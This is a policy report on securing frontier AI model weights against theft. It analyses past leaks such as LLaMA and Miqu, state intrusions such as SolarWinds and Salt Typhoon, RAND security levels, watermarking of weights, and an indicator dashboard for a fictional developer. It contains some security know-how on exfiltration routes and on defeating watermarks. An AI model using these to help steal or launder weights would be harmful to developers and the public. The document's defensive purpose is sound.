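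AAL-1 is too low for assessing resistance to weight theft, because an auditor who can only query a model and read company statements learns almost nothing about who could copy the weights. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor could examine a red-team exercise properly, by reading the plan and the testers' full report and interviewing the defenders. The auditor should also choose which copy of the model the testers attack. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may have many versions of its models, including some that it has transferred to a customer's data centre, and that an audit of the best-protected version can mislead people about the rest.

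Brundage and colleagues also want the lead auditor to see the results of security tests even when the developer hires the testers separately. They do not consider a company's internal audit team independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own. The EU rules for financial firms are somewhat looser, since they allow internal testers but require outside ones for every third test.

Giving assessors access adds some risk. The EU rules require testers to delete stolen passwords and remove any backdoors when they finish. An auditor can review the exercise without access to the weights, using only the plan, the defenders' logs, the list of leg-ups and the retest results. Anyone who holds those documents knows the routes to the weights, so the developer should protect them almost as carefully as the weights.

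## Past leaks of model weights and the signs that preceded them

A few companies have had model weights leak. Enough is public about three of these leaks, and about one break-in where the intruder took other information, to ask which indicators would have changed beforehand.

### Two leaks by approved recipients

The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked through people Meta had chosen to receive them. On 24 February 2023, the company offered LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a user posted a torrent of the files on the anonymous message board 4chan. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no single server to shut down. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*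 dates the post to 2 March. Someone then publicly proposed adding the torrent link to LLaMA's GitHub page, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth.

Whoever made the torrent of Meta's LLaMA weights left their personal download link in it. Shawn Presser, a developer who posts as shawwn (2023), found that the link still worked and downloaded the files directly from Meta at 220 megabytes per second. At that speed the full set, about 235 gigabytes, takes 18 minutes. Meta shut the link within two hours of his publicising it, and 90 minutes later he had put a copy on another hosting service. *llama-dl*, the page where he shared his download script, gives torrent speeds as of 4 March, so the leaked link apparently stayed open for about two days after the first post. The page also records a complete download in 98 minutes on a slower connection, so even the two-hour response was too slow to stop a stranger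 from copying everything.

Meta did not deny the leak. It filed takedown requests and told Vice that its release strategy still balanced "responsibility and openness" (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). Fortune (2023) reported that Meta also said it would not stop its open research. The takedowns achieved little, since users were soon running the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop.

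In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta that it should have known LLaMA would spread. Their letter (US Senate, 2023) asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them. More than three months after the release, the senators evidently did not know how many people Meta had approved, which is the most basic measure of access.

Mistral, a French developer, lost a model in a similar way. On about 28 January 2024, according to VentureBeat, someone posted a model called "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that the model expected prompts in Mistral's format and came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. The leaked copy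 was a compressed and watermarked version of an old model Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2.

Mensch said that Mistral finished the main training of the leaked model on the day it released its first model, in late September 2023. Customers may therefore have held copies for up to four months before one of their employees published the leaked model. He also said Mistral had distributed it "quite openly". The company did not appear to plan to have the files removed. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Mensch only suggested, jokingly, that the poster credit Mistral.

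### Break-ins at NovelAI and OpenAI

NovelAI is a subscription service that writes stories and draws anime-style pictures. It launched its image generator on 3 October 2022, and three days later its owner, Anlatan, announced that someone had broken into its GitHub repository and leaked source code. The method was still not public two months later, so outsiders could not tell whether the intruder used a software flaw, a stolen password or an exposed key.

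The announcement mentioned only source code. The better evidence that a model also leaked is a takedown notice dated 30 November, 55 days after the announcement. Anlatan (2022) told GitHub in the notice that a user was distributing "our model and development code" for the second time, and listed 23 other copies of the user's repository. Anlatan knew of the break-in by the time of the announcement, but the intruder may have first got in well before then.

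On the same form, Anlatan answered "No" when asked whether it claimed to have technical measures controlling access to its work. This is poor evidence that the weights were unprotected, because the question concerns copy-protection law and the notice also states that the user was not authorised to access the original repository.

In 2023 a hacker reportedly compromised OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of models that companies use internally. The intrusion became public in 2024, and press reports described no theft of weights.

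The OpenAI hacker took messages, so the breach would not have changed a count of people with access to the weights. But if someone pastes a working key to the weight storage into a chat channel, everyone who can read the channel effectively has access to the weights. The same is true of a key in a code repository. A developer should therefore search both its messages and its code for keys.

### Exposures in 2026 that did not include weights

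Anthropic had several lapses in the spring of 2026 that involved assets other than model weights. In March a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about its Mythos Preview model early. Later that month the company accidentally published roughly 1,900 files containing about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its coding tool. JBizNews reported that the files did not include model weights and that Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) also records the exposure in a public register of AI incidents.

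None of the indicators discussed so far would have warned of the packaging error, because nobody gained new access and no attacker needed to exploit a flaw. The relevant control is an automatic check of every package for files that should not be in it, and the indicator is the share of releases that go through the check. The size of frontier weights reduces the risk of this kind of leak, because an engineer is far more likely to overlook 1,900 small text files than two terabytes of weights.

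In April, outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, but they could only send it prompts. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people probably had access across the 40 companies in the model's limited release, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. Those people could use the model without holding its weights, so a developer should count them separately from people who can access the weights.

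### Which indicators would have moved

The table applies each indicator to the four cases. "Known" marks something that a participant stated or that the leaked files revealed. "Inferred" marks a conclusion drawn from how the leak happened, since the companies' indicator readings from the time are not public.

| Indicator | NovelAI, October 2022 | LLaMA, March 2023 | Miqu, January 2024 | OpenAI messages, 2023 |
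|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies and holders | Unknown: the number of people and programs that could reach the model | Known: outsiders began receiving copies after 24 February. Inferred: the count rose about a week before the leak, by an unknown amount | Known: customers held copies. Inferred: the count rose up to four months before the leak | Inferred: no change for the weights |
| Detection time | Inferred: no reading until after the break-in | Inferred: no warning, because Meta permitted the download | Inferred: no warning, because the copy was on a customer's machines | Inferred: useful only if it covered the messaging system |
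| Open flaws | Unknown: the way in was not public | Inferred: no change, because the leaker had permission | Inferred: no change | Inferred: a count limited to machines near the weights would have missed the messaging system |
| Insider flags | Inferred: no change, if the intruder came from outside | Inferred: no change, because the leaker was probably not a Meta employee | Known: the leaker worked for a customer. Inferred: no flag at Mistral | Inferred: no change, if the hacker came from outside |
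| Exercise results | Inferred: testers with an employee's login might have reached the model | Inferred: testers with one researcher's link would have had the files in under two hours | Inferred: testers with a customer's copy would have succeeded at once | Inferred: a clean result on the weights would have said nothing about messages |

The number of copies and holders is the only indicator that clearly rose before a leak. It rose in two of the three cases where weights got out, though by how much is unknown. Such a rise could matter because small risks add up across holders. As a rough example, if Meta had approved 1,000 researchers and each had an independent 0.1% chance of passing the files on, the chance of at least one leak would have been 63%.

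LLaMA also shows how little time the warning can give, since only six days passed between 24 February and 2 March. If a board sees its indicators every 30 days, there is an 80% chance that no report falls within a given six-day window, in which case Meta's directors would have seen the figure after the leak. A limit on the number of holders therefore has to apply before the developer sends out a copy, when someone can still refuse. RAND's later SL3 limit, which lets at most 20 people make copies, would have forced Meta to decide whether to refuse as soon as a twenty-first person could download the files.

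Meta might have gone ahead anyway. It wanted researchers to have the model, and it defended the policy after the leak. The rising number of people with access would have been a sign both that the plan was working and that a leak was more likely. An access limit is useful only if the company has already decided that few people should hold the weights.

Detection time was a poor indicator in the LLaMA and Miqu leaks because Meta and Mistral had given out the files themselves, so no alarm on outgoing data could have distinguished the leaker's copy from everyone else's. A developer that never gives weights to outsiders could lose them only through the kinds of intrusion and insider theft that detection is meant to catch. The two leaks therefore provide little evidence about whether fast detection would help such a developer.

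Meta could have used its download records to notice the leak sooner. A personal link that suddenly serves many different IP addresses has almost certainly been shared. An alert when a second address used a link might have let Meta cut off the direct downloads within minutes, though the torrent would have continued. Links that expire after one use would also have stopped the direct downloads, without any monitoring.

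### What four cases can support

Two of the three leaks came through approved recipients, but we can't tell from three cases how common that route is. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share would run from about 9% to 99%. They aren't a random sample, because people learned of them only after someone published the files.

The cases also lack a comparison group. Other developers have shared weights with selected customers or researchers and may never have had a leak, but nobody has counted them. The cases therefore show that a rise in the number of holders can precede a leak, but not how often it does. The insurance studies could estimate a ratio because they also covered companies without incidents.

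The companies also had less to lose than a frontier developer does now. Miqu was an old model when it leaked, and Meta had designed LLaMA for distribution to researchers. A possible fourth leak, in August 2022, involved the image generator Stable Diffusion, which was due for release. According to the AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn*, the model reportedly appeared on 4chan before its release date. None of these is a confirmed state theft from a leading developer.

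No state theft of model weights has been confirmed, but that is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the model keeps serving customers. All the leakers discussed here published their copies, but a government that wanted to use a model in secret would have good reason not to. Most of the top-tier state operations known to RAND's interviewees never became public.

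The absence of a reported theft is weak evidence that none occurred. Suppose a director believes there is a 20% chance that a state stole a particular model three years ago, and that a secret theft has a 10% chance of coming to light each year. If the theft happened, the chance that it would still be secret is 0.9³, or 73%, so three years without news should lower the director's estimate only from 20% to about 15%. If such thefts had a 90% chance of coming to light each year, as a leak on 4chan probably does, three years without news would lower the estimate to about 0.02%. These inputs are invented, but the result depends mostly on how likely a theft is to come to light, which nobody knows for state attackers.

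Google had records of a former engineer's uploads for about 19 months before it searched them. A board should therefore consider "no confirmed thefts" together with how thoroughly the company has searched for thefts.

### Recognising a stolen copy

If a copy surfaces, the owner wants to prove that it is theirs and find out who leaked it. The simplest way to search for exact copies is to compute a file's hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the hashes of files on public model sites. This would have worked for LLaMA, because the files from Meta's link were identical to those in the torrent. It fails once someone compresses the weights or trains them further.

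Giving each recipient a unique identifier helps to trace a leak. At Meta, the identifier was the download link, and shawwn thought the company could find the leaker by comparing the link with its list of approved researchers. Analytics India Magazine described the identifier as a code added to the leaked model to track down leakers. According to the first-hand account, it was a working link in an accompanying file. This is a much weaker safeguard, because a leaker who had looked through the folder could have deleted it.

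Marks inside the weights are harder to remove. The developer changes some of the numbers very slightly, in a different pattern for each recipient, and records who got which pattern. Six yes-or-no changes can distinguish 64 recipients, though a practical scheme would repeat each change many times in case some are lost. Compressing the weights from 16 bits per number to four reduces the values each number can take from up to 65,536 to 16, and this rounding wipes out small changes. Two recipients who compare their files can also see where the copies differ, and may be able to remove the mark.

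Mensch called the leaked Miqu file watermarked, but his post did not explain how the mark worked or whether it had led him to the customer. Since the file was also compressed, either the mark survived compression or Mistral added it afterwards. Mistral's quick confirmation shows that it could recognise its own model, but not that it did so using the watermark. It could also have recognised the model from its behaviour or by comparing the weights with its own copy.

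A developer can also build a mark into a model's behaviour by training it to give particular odd answers to a set of secret prompts. The developer can then send those prompts to any suspicious model it can query, without needing the model's file. Suppose there are 20 prompts, and an unrelated model gives the planted answer to each 1% of the time. The chance that it gives five or more is about 1 in 700,000. A stolen copy that still gives 60% of the planted answers after further training would almost always give at least five. With five as the threshold, the developer could test 1,000 unrelated models with only about a 0.1% chance of wrongly accusing any of them.

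Such a test has to allow for models that share an origin. Miqu and many other models descend from Llama 2, so a resemblance between two models may show only that both started from the same public weights. The developer should add its mark after it last uses anyone else's weights, and test the mark on other models from the same family. Distillation also complicates the test, because a model trained on the owner's outputs could pick up some planted answers if its training data happened to include the secret prompts.

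None of these marks can reveal a copy that a thief keeps on an isolated network and uses only for secret work. To detect such a theft, the owner has only its own logs of who read the weights and where data went, which is a reason to keep those logs for years instead of months. The marks are still worth having because they cost little and a thief may sell, share or lose control of the model.

The useful figure for a board is the share of model copies that carry a mark the company has tested after compression and further training. The total has to include internal versions as well as copies sent to partners. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds of internal versions that companies keep for research, including models without safety training and models deliberately trained to misbehave, and warns that some may never go through a full evaluation. Suppose a developer has marked 47 of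 its 50 copies, and the other three are versions without safeguards. It would report 94%, even though the unmarked copies are the ones a thief could misuse most easily.

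## Whether routine metrics show resistance to state attackers

No known weight leak is a confirmed theft by a government, so these leaks cannot show whether access counts, patch speeds and detection times would warn of such a theft. The closest evidence comes from state intrusions into other organisations, many of which had large security teams and tracked the usual metrics.

### The case against routine metrics, and the reply

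Routine metrics are based on attacks that someone noticed. CISA lists a flaw as exploited after seeing an attacker use it, security vendors write detection rules from the traces of past break-ins, and a developer's planted test events imitate thefts that its own staff can imagine. These metrics therefore leave out attacks that nobody noticed, and this gap is widest for the most capable states, because most of their operations never become public.

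A state can also study a company for months and choose the best route to the weights. Suppose there are ten routes, and an attacker has a 60% chance of success on one and a 1% chance on each of the others. An attacker who picks at random succeeds 6.9% of the time, while one who finds the best route succeeds 60% of the time. A dashboard that covers only the other nine routes would be accurate about each of them but miss nearly all the risk.

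A state attacker may use tools the defender does not know about. Zero-days never appear in patching figures, and a state can buy the same security software the developer uses and practise against it until no alert fires. A high detection rate on planted events may therefore be weak evidence that the developer would detect a state attack.

Routine metrics are still relevant to state attackers because states often use ordinary weaknesses. A zero-day loses much of its value once a defender discovers it, so attackers who can get in with a guessed password have good reason to save the zero-day. If so, a developer with old, unpatched servers next to its weights cannot be secure against states, whatever else it has done. Routine metrics could therefore show that a developer is vulnerable to states, but could not prove that it is secure.

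On this view, poor metrics are stronger evidence than good ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of companies could resist a state attacker, and that 95% of those companies and 60% of the others have good metrics. Good metrics then raise the chance that a company could resist from 10% to 15%, while poor metrics lower it to 1.4%. The reply therefore depends on whether victims' routine metrics looked poor during real state intrusions.

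### SolarWinds, Microsoft and the telecoms

SolarWinds sells Orion, software that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Hackers whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the system that builds Orion and hid a backdoor in its updates, which SolarWinds signed and distributed from late March 2020. About 18,000 customers installed an affected version. The hackers went further into only a small fraction of them, including about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies by the White House's count. The backdoor waited up to two weeks before contacting its operators. In some networks, the hackers then forged login tokens, which show that a user has already signed in, so they looked like ordinary staff.

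FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant, uncovered the campaign in December 2020 after its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone for an employee's login checks. Wired reported in 2023 that the Justice Department had seen odd traffic in May 2020 from a server running Orion, but nobody who looked into it at the time found the cause.

In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft links to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens meant the forged ones also worked for corporate and government accounts. The group read mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

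The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major hacks, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but it had stopped replacing such keys by hand after the process caused an outage. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. When the Board reported, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. The State Department had found the intrusion using its own detection rule and a type of log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive licence.

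In 2024 US officials disclosed that a Chinese group called Salt Typhoon had broken into telephone and internet companies. It collected call records and reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. Anne Neuberger, then a White House cybersecurity official, said a single administrator account at one carrier could reach more than 100,000 routers. Cisco's Talos unit, which investigated some of the cases, reported that the intruders had mostly logged in to network equipment with valid credentials. In one case they had probably used a flaw that Cisco fixed in 2018, and in one case they had kept their access for more than three years. In August 2025 the NSA, CISA and agencies from other countries said they had not seen the group use any zero-days.

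The table lists the readings routine metrics would probably have shown. These are inferences from the published accounts, since the victims' dashboards are not public.

| Figure | SolarWinds customers, 2020 | Microsoft, 2023 | Telecoms, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch speed | Good: the fastest updaters installed the backdoor first | No warning: the flaw was in Microsoft's own service, with no patch overdue | Poor where old equipment lacked fixes, possibly good where the group had valid logins |
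| Detection time | Nothing to report for up to eight and a half months | Nothing to report until a customer called | Nothing to report, in one case for over three years |
| Access count | Unchanged, since forged tokens imitated existing users | Unchanged, since the key was not a person or an account | Very poor at the carrier with the 100,000-router account |
| Who found it | FireEye, itself a victim | The State Department, a customer | CISA saw the group first on federal networks, according to its director; T-Mobile said it caught intruders itself |

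Detection time performed worst, giving no warning in any of the three cases. A board would have kept seeing the previous quarter's good result.

The telecom cases best support the reply, since several of the companies' weaknesses were old and measurable. SolarWinds supports the original argument, because a customer that waited months to update would have had worse patching figures but been safer. However, the SolarWinds campaign also relied partly on ordinary weaknesses. CISA's acting director said in January 2021 that about 30% of the known victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds, and the agency found that the intruders had also guessed passwords.

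The Microsoft case supports both sides. The overdue key was an ordinary failure that anyone with a list of keys and their dates could have spotted, but a normal dashboard would have left it out because it covers patching, detection and access. A developer can add the age of the oldest active key that can unlock the weights and the largest number of sensitive machines that any one account can control. Both are easy to calculate. But these metrics are based on past intrusions, and the next state attacker may use another method.

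All three intrusions were also eventually discovered. If states use their best tools where discovery would harm them most, the undiscovered operations probably relied less on old flaws and guessed passwords. The reply is therefore right about poor metrics, but anyone judging from known cases would probably overestimate how often good metrics would help.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale, on which defences designed for state attackers begin at SL4. The newspaper attributed the ratings to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. The ratings describe how well the companies could resist an attack and, as newmoney's Greek summary of the article notes, are not a finding that anyone has stolen a model.

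Two former officials supported the criticism on the record. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and is now research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has studied both companies' security. Gupta quotes her in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Neuberger, who had counted the telecom victims for the White House, said the companies could do much more and that someone should require them to.

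Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), a secondary account on a small news site. In the other summaries, Anthropic says only that it has invested heavily in protecting its weights and that the problem requires continued work with governments. OpenAI told the Financial Times that protecting weights was among its highest priorities and that it uses several layers of defence, including its own most advanced models.

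If the objection is accurate, it weakens the exact rating. An assessor without inside access can't test whether an approval rule has a bypass, or credit a safeguard that the company keeps secret, so the true level could be higher or lower. "Just below SL3" is also imprecise, because it could describe a company that lacks one SL3 safeguard or one that meets only SL2, and those are very different positions.

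Anthropic had already accepted the objection, so it does not affect the broader conclusion. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report says its protections are designed for cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage. Their scope excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel zero-day chains (several unknown flaws used in sequence). Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. It had described its weight security as a defence against non-state threats since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

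This wording leaves unclear whether Anthropic aims to stop a state attacker that uses no zero-days. Salt Typhoon, as the agencies described it, was that kind of attacker. It is not on Anthropic's list of attackers to stop, but it is not clearly among those the company excludes either. A board could reasonably ask whether Anthropic aims to stop such attacks, because ordinary access and patching figures would be most informative about them.

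Anthropic also expects protecting its weights to get harder. It is adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and it thinks attackers' abilities may grow faster than its defences. Stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive as Anthropic makes distillation and fraudulent accounts more difficult. A developer's routine metrics could therefore all hold steady while its resistance to states declined.

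The NSA warned on 2 December that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although US officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. According to Gupta, the two companies had developed software able to break some encryption standards. If a model could reproduce such discoveries, a state would have another reason to steal it.

### Checking whether structural safeguards exist

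The SolarWinds attack offers some evidence for a different kind of metric, one that measures defences that work even when an organisation does not recognise the attack. In a 2021 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, CISA said that blocking outgoing connections from Orion servers would have neutralised the backdoor. It had seen victims that blocked these connections, and the hackers got no further into their networks. CISA cautioned that not every agency could have worked under such a restriction.

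A blocked connection is a structural safeguard, a design feature that closes a route or limits a loss whatever tool the attacker uses. A board can ask whether such a safeguard exists and whether anyone has tested it. The answers avoid the main weakness of routine metrics because they don't depend on how many attacks someone noticed last quarter.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, contains the most detailed public list for the highest level, SL5. The task force, a non-profit that began work in March 2025, wants developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft credits security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic as contributors, though they may not endorse all of it.

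The draft adds requirements to a US government catalogue of security controls, in ten families:

- access control
- configuration management
- identification of devices and users
- physical protection
- programme management
- personnel security
- purchasing of systems and services
- supply-chain risk
- protection of communications
- integrity of software and data

This version covers only measures that take years to prepare, so a company could meet every requirement in it and still fall well short of SL5.

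Its rules for buildings come from those for US rooms where staff handle classified intelligence. Any machine with a network path to protected models must sit in a sealed area with no wireless devices and, as a rule, no windows. Shielding keeps electromagnetic signals from leaking out, because an attacker may be able to reconstruct data from them. The racks that hold the weights need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

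The draft requires AI chips that can stop the host computer from reading their memory, even if an attacker fully controls the host. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips do not fully meet this requirement, because their memory protection depends on the server's main processor and NVIDIA's security claims exclude physical attacks. A developer running on Blackwell would therefore have to report this safeguard as absent, no matter how good its patching is.

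Staff fall into five sensitivity levels according to how close they get to the protected models. The company rescreens people at the lowest level every 18 months and those at the highest every 13. Only people at the highest level may enter the sealed areas without an escort, and they must always go in groups of at least two.

The table combines some of these safeguards with RAND's benchmarks for SL4 and SL5. The tests in the last column are suggestions, except for chip sampling, which the draft requires.

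| Safeguard | Source | Count it as present only if |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to code that handles the weights wait 24 hours | RAND, SL4 | A test change sent through the emergency route also has to wait |
| Hardware limits how fast data leaves | RAND, SL4, and the SL5 draft | Testers with administrator rights on the inside cannot exceed the limit |
| No connection to outside networks | RAND, SL5, and the SL5 draft | An inspector traces every cable and finds no exempt link |
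| Nobody works alone with the weights | RAND, SL5, and the SL5 draft | Door records show no period with one person inside |
| Encryption devices from two manufacturers on each link between sites | SL5 draft | Both are in use, and the link fails if either stops |
| Chips that keep the host out of their memory | SL5 draft | A sample of delivered chips passes before the company accepts the rest |

A partly installed safeguard should count as absent. If the hardware limit covers 19 of 20 exits, an attacker can use the twentieth. Because one gap can be enough, the board should see the missing safeguards by name, not just a total such as "five of six." "Untested" should be a separate answer, because equipment can be in place but switched off.

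Even a yes in every row would not prove that a state attacker would fail. Software still has to enter the protected area, and attackers reached SolarWinds' customers through a backdoor in the company's software. Checking digital signatures would not have caught the backdoor, because SolarWinds' own build system had signed it. Complete isolation would have kept the backdoor from contacting its operators, but not from damaging systems inside the protected area.

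No one has settled what the safeguards must contain, either. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether encrypted links between distant sites can resist a state, and whether a company's certification of its own rooms means much without a government inspection. A board should know that an answer of "yes" may mean the company meets a requirement that the people who wrote it still doubt.

### Research speed and government help

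The burden of these safeguards is clearest in the limit on outgoing data. In the draft, weights stay in enclaves, isolated groups of machines that each occupy a single site, and hardware caps how fast data can leave. The draft does not specify the cap. For a 2-terabyte model, a cap of about 500 kilobits per second would make a full copy take a year. If a compressed and partial copy of 125 gigabytes would be dangerous, the cap would have to be about 32 kilobits per second for that copy to take a year.

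At roughly four bytes per token, a limit of 32 kilobits per second allows about 1,000 tokens a second out of the whole enclave, enough for 20 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each. A developer that wanted thousands of agents to do research would have to keep most of their output inside. The draft suggests removing the model's reasoning text, combining results before they leave, or sending out only a plan for weaker models to carry out.

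Researchers also could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because all code would need testing and a signature first. Enclaves are not allowed to connect directly to one another, and anything over the cap has to travel on encrypted disks. Training one model across several sites might therefore be impossible without new methods. Rosen likewise said that isolating systems, tightening supply chains and limiting staff access could slow model development.

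A company that accepts these delays alone could fall behind competitors that don't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives this as the reason it separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The policy recommends security roughly in line with SL4 once models can automate AI research, but says Anthropic cannot commit to that unilaterally. Anthropic does promise to meet the recommendations where it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. Neuberger's view that someone should require better security addresses the same problem, since a rule for every developer would delay them all.

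Thiergart and colleagues describe a company approaching fully automated AI research as the main case for SL5, one level above Anthropic's recommendation. They also note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. If both schedules hold, such systems could arrive before the security that the task force thinks they need.

Anthropic has started research into security beyond its present level, which it calls moonshot security, and set itself a deadline of 30 September 2026 for the first phase. On 19 October it said it had broadly achieved the substance of the first goal by building a prototype of its key workflows under extreme security practices. This is the company's own assessment, and the prototype does not yet protect the weights in daily use. But it could provide a measurement of how much these practices slow research, which the public debate lacks.

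A private company cannot provide some safeguards on its own. The draft's screening process includes a form modelled on the one for US security clearances, but the company can check the answers only against sources it can legally use. Thiergart and colleagues call such vetting inherently limited and say developers may need government involvement. The strongest certified encryption devices are available only to the government and its contractors. Rosen also wants companies to have access to classified threat assessments, where they could learn of methods that are not on any public list of exploited flaws.

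Developers are recruiting people with government experience. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, states that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for roles monitoring its own staff. OpenAI has also put turnstiles and closed-off areas in its offices, and Meta bars other staff from the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. These measures address real threats. Anthropic reports in its stock-market filing that people using false identities have applied for jobs there and that it expects more to try. But hiring former intelligence officers doesn't give a company the legal authority to search government records on applicants.

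Government help would not guarantee protection either, since SolarWinds' victims included nine federal agencies. That help can take years to arrange, and so can the chips, because their makers have to design in the security features before production. For each missing safeguard, the developer should therefore record whether it can install the safeguard alone and, if not, whose help it needs and when it asked for it. A company that plans to reach SL5 in 2029 but has not yet approached its chip supplier is already behind schedule, even if its routine metrics are excellent.

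## Assembling the indicators and setting limits

Structural safeguards rarely change, so a board can review them individually once or twice a year. Between reviews, it needs a short set of figures that can change from week to week, with limits it agreed in advance. The set below uses made-up figures for a fictional developer, Calder.

Calder has 400 machines at two sites that can reach the weights. Its best model takes up 2 terabytes, but its security team thinks even a compressed, partial copy of 125 gigabytes would be dangerous. All data leaving the weight network passes through a gateway that caps the total rate at 10 megabits per second. At that speed, sending out 125 gigabytes would take about 28 hours.

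| Indicator | Source, owner and frequency | Amber limit and action | Red limit and action | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective access: people at Calder or a partner who can read or copy the weights, or may request to | Access diagram and partners' staff lists; head of access; weekly and before each new grant | Over 40: remove one person for each one added | Over 50: stop new grants, get back to 50 within a week or explain to the board in writing | Weak: a mechanical argument, and a rise before two leaks |
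| People who can act alone: those who can copy the weights without a second person's approval | Attempts to bypass the approval rule; head of access; monthly | None | 1: remove the right that day and search the logs for its use | Mechanical argument only |
| Unregistered copies: full, partial or compressed copies missing from the register | Storage scans; head of infrastructure; weekly | None | 1: lock the copy within 24 hours and find out who read it | Mechanical argument only |
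| Exit speed: the total rate at which data can leave, including by exempt routes | Trial transfers; head of networks; daily | Over 10 megabits per second: close the extra route within a week | 20: close it that day | Strong for copying over a network, none for stolen disks |
| Missed copying tests: of 20 a quarter, those the defenders did not stop within 14 hours | Testers' records; head of detection; after each test | 1: find the cause and repeat the test within a week | 2, or a failed repeat: take the weights off the site | Direct, but only for thefts the testers thought of |
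| Log coverage: share of machines with a route to the weights that send complete logs, at the worst site | Machine inventory and log store; head of detection; daily | Under 100%: restore within 24 hours | Under 95%: take the weights off the site until the logs return | Indirect: missing logs hid events in known incidents |
| Oldest exploited flaw: days since the fix for any known-exploited flaw still open on a machine with a route to the weights | Scanner and firmware inventory; head of infrastructure; daily | 3 days: patch or isolate within 24 hours | 7 days: disconnect the machine | Best statistics of the ten, but from ordinary crime |
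| Oldest unreviewed insider flag on anyone with effective access | Flag queue; head of insider risk; hourly | 7 hours: call in a second reviewer | 14 hours: pause the person's access until the review ends | A few cases with no comparison group |
| Oldest key that can unlock the weights | Key inventory; head of access; weekly | 75 days: schedule a replacement | 90 days: replace within 24 hours | One state intrusion, at Microsoft |
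| Open tested routes: routes on which red-teamers reached the decoy weights and no retest has failed | Red-team reports; chief information security officer; after each exercise | None | 1: add no people or sites until a retest fails | Direct, for attackers no stronger than the testers |

Three indicators have no amber limit because a single case may already mean that a route to the weights is open. Each indicator's owner is the person who must act on it. Campos and colleagues recommend that a separate senior risk executive advise and challenge owners without making the decisions. Calder follows that advice, and its internal auditors also recompute two randomly chosen indicators each quarter.

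### Where the limits come from

Some limits follow from copying time. Calder wants to stop a theft with half of the 28 hours to spare, which gives its defenders 14 hours for copying tests and insider flags. The red limit on exit speed is 20 megabits per second because the dangerous copy would leave in 13.9 hours at that speed, too soon for a team that used its full 14 hours.

These limits don't require guessing who might attack, but they depend on the size of the smallest dangerous copy. If better compression shrank that copy to 60 gigabytes, the copying time would fall to 13.3 hours and the 14-hour limit would be too loose, although nothing on the dashboard had changed. Calder therefore has to re-estimate the size for each new model. Calder also can't use copying time to set limits on key age or the number of people with access.

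For those, a board can start from the highest yearly chance of theft it will accept. Campos and colleagues describe a risk tolerance as a budget that a developer can divide among risks. Calder's board accepts 1% a year and allots half of it to attackers who work through people with access. Calder requires two-person approval. If *p* is again the yearly chance that an attacker controls a given person, the limit is the largest number of people *n* for which

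1 − (1 − *p*²)^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2) ≤ 0.5%

With *p* at 0.2%, the answer is 50, which is Calder's red limit.

The limit is only as reliable as the guess at *p*. If *p* is really 0.4%, the limit should be 25, and if it is 0.1%, the limit could be 100. Any route that nobody has listed also uses up part of the 1% without being counted. The method can still show which way a limit should move. For example, if the tolerance also counts severity and the theft of Calder's next model would do three times as much damage, the acceptable chance of theft falls to a third and the limit drops from 50 people to 29, even if Calder's security stays the same.

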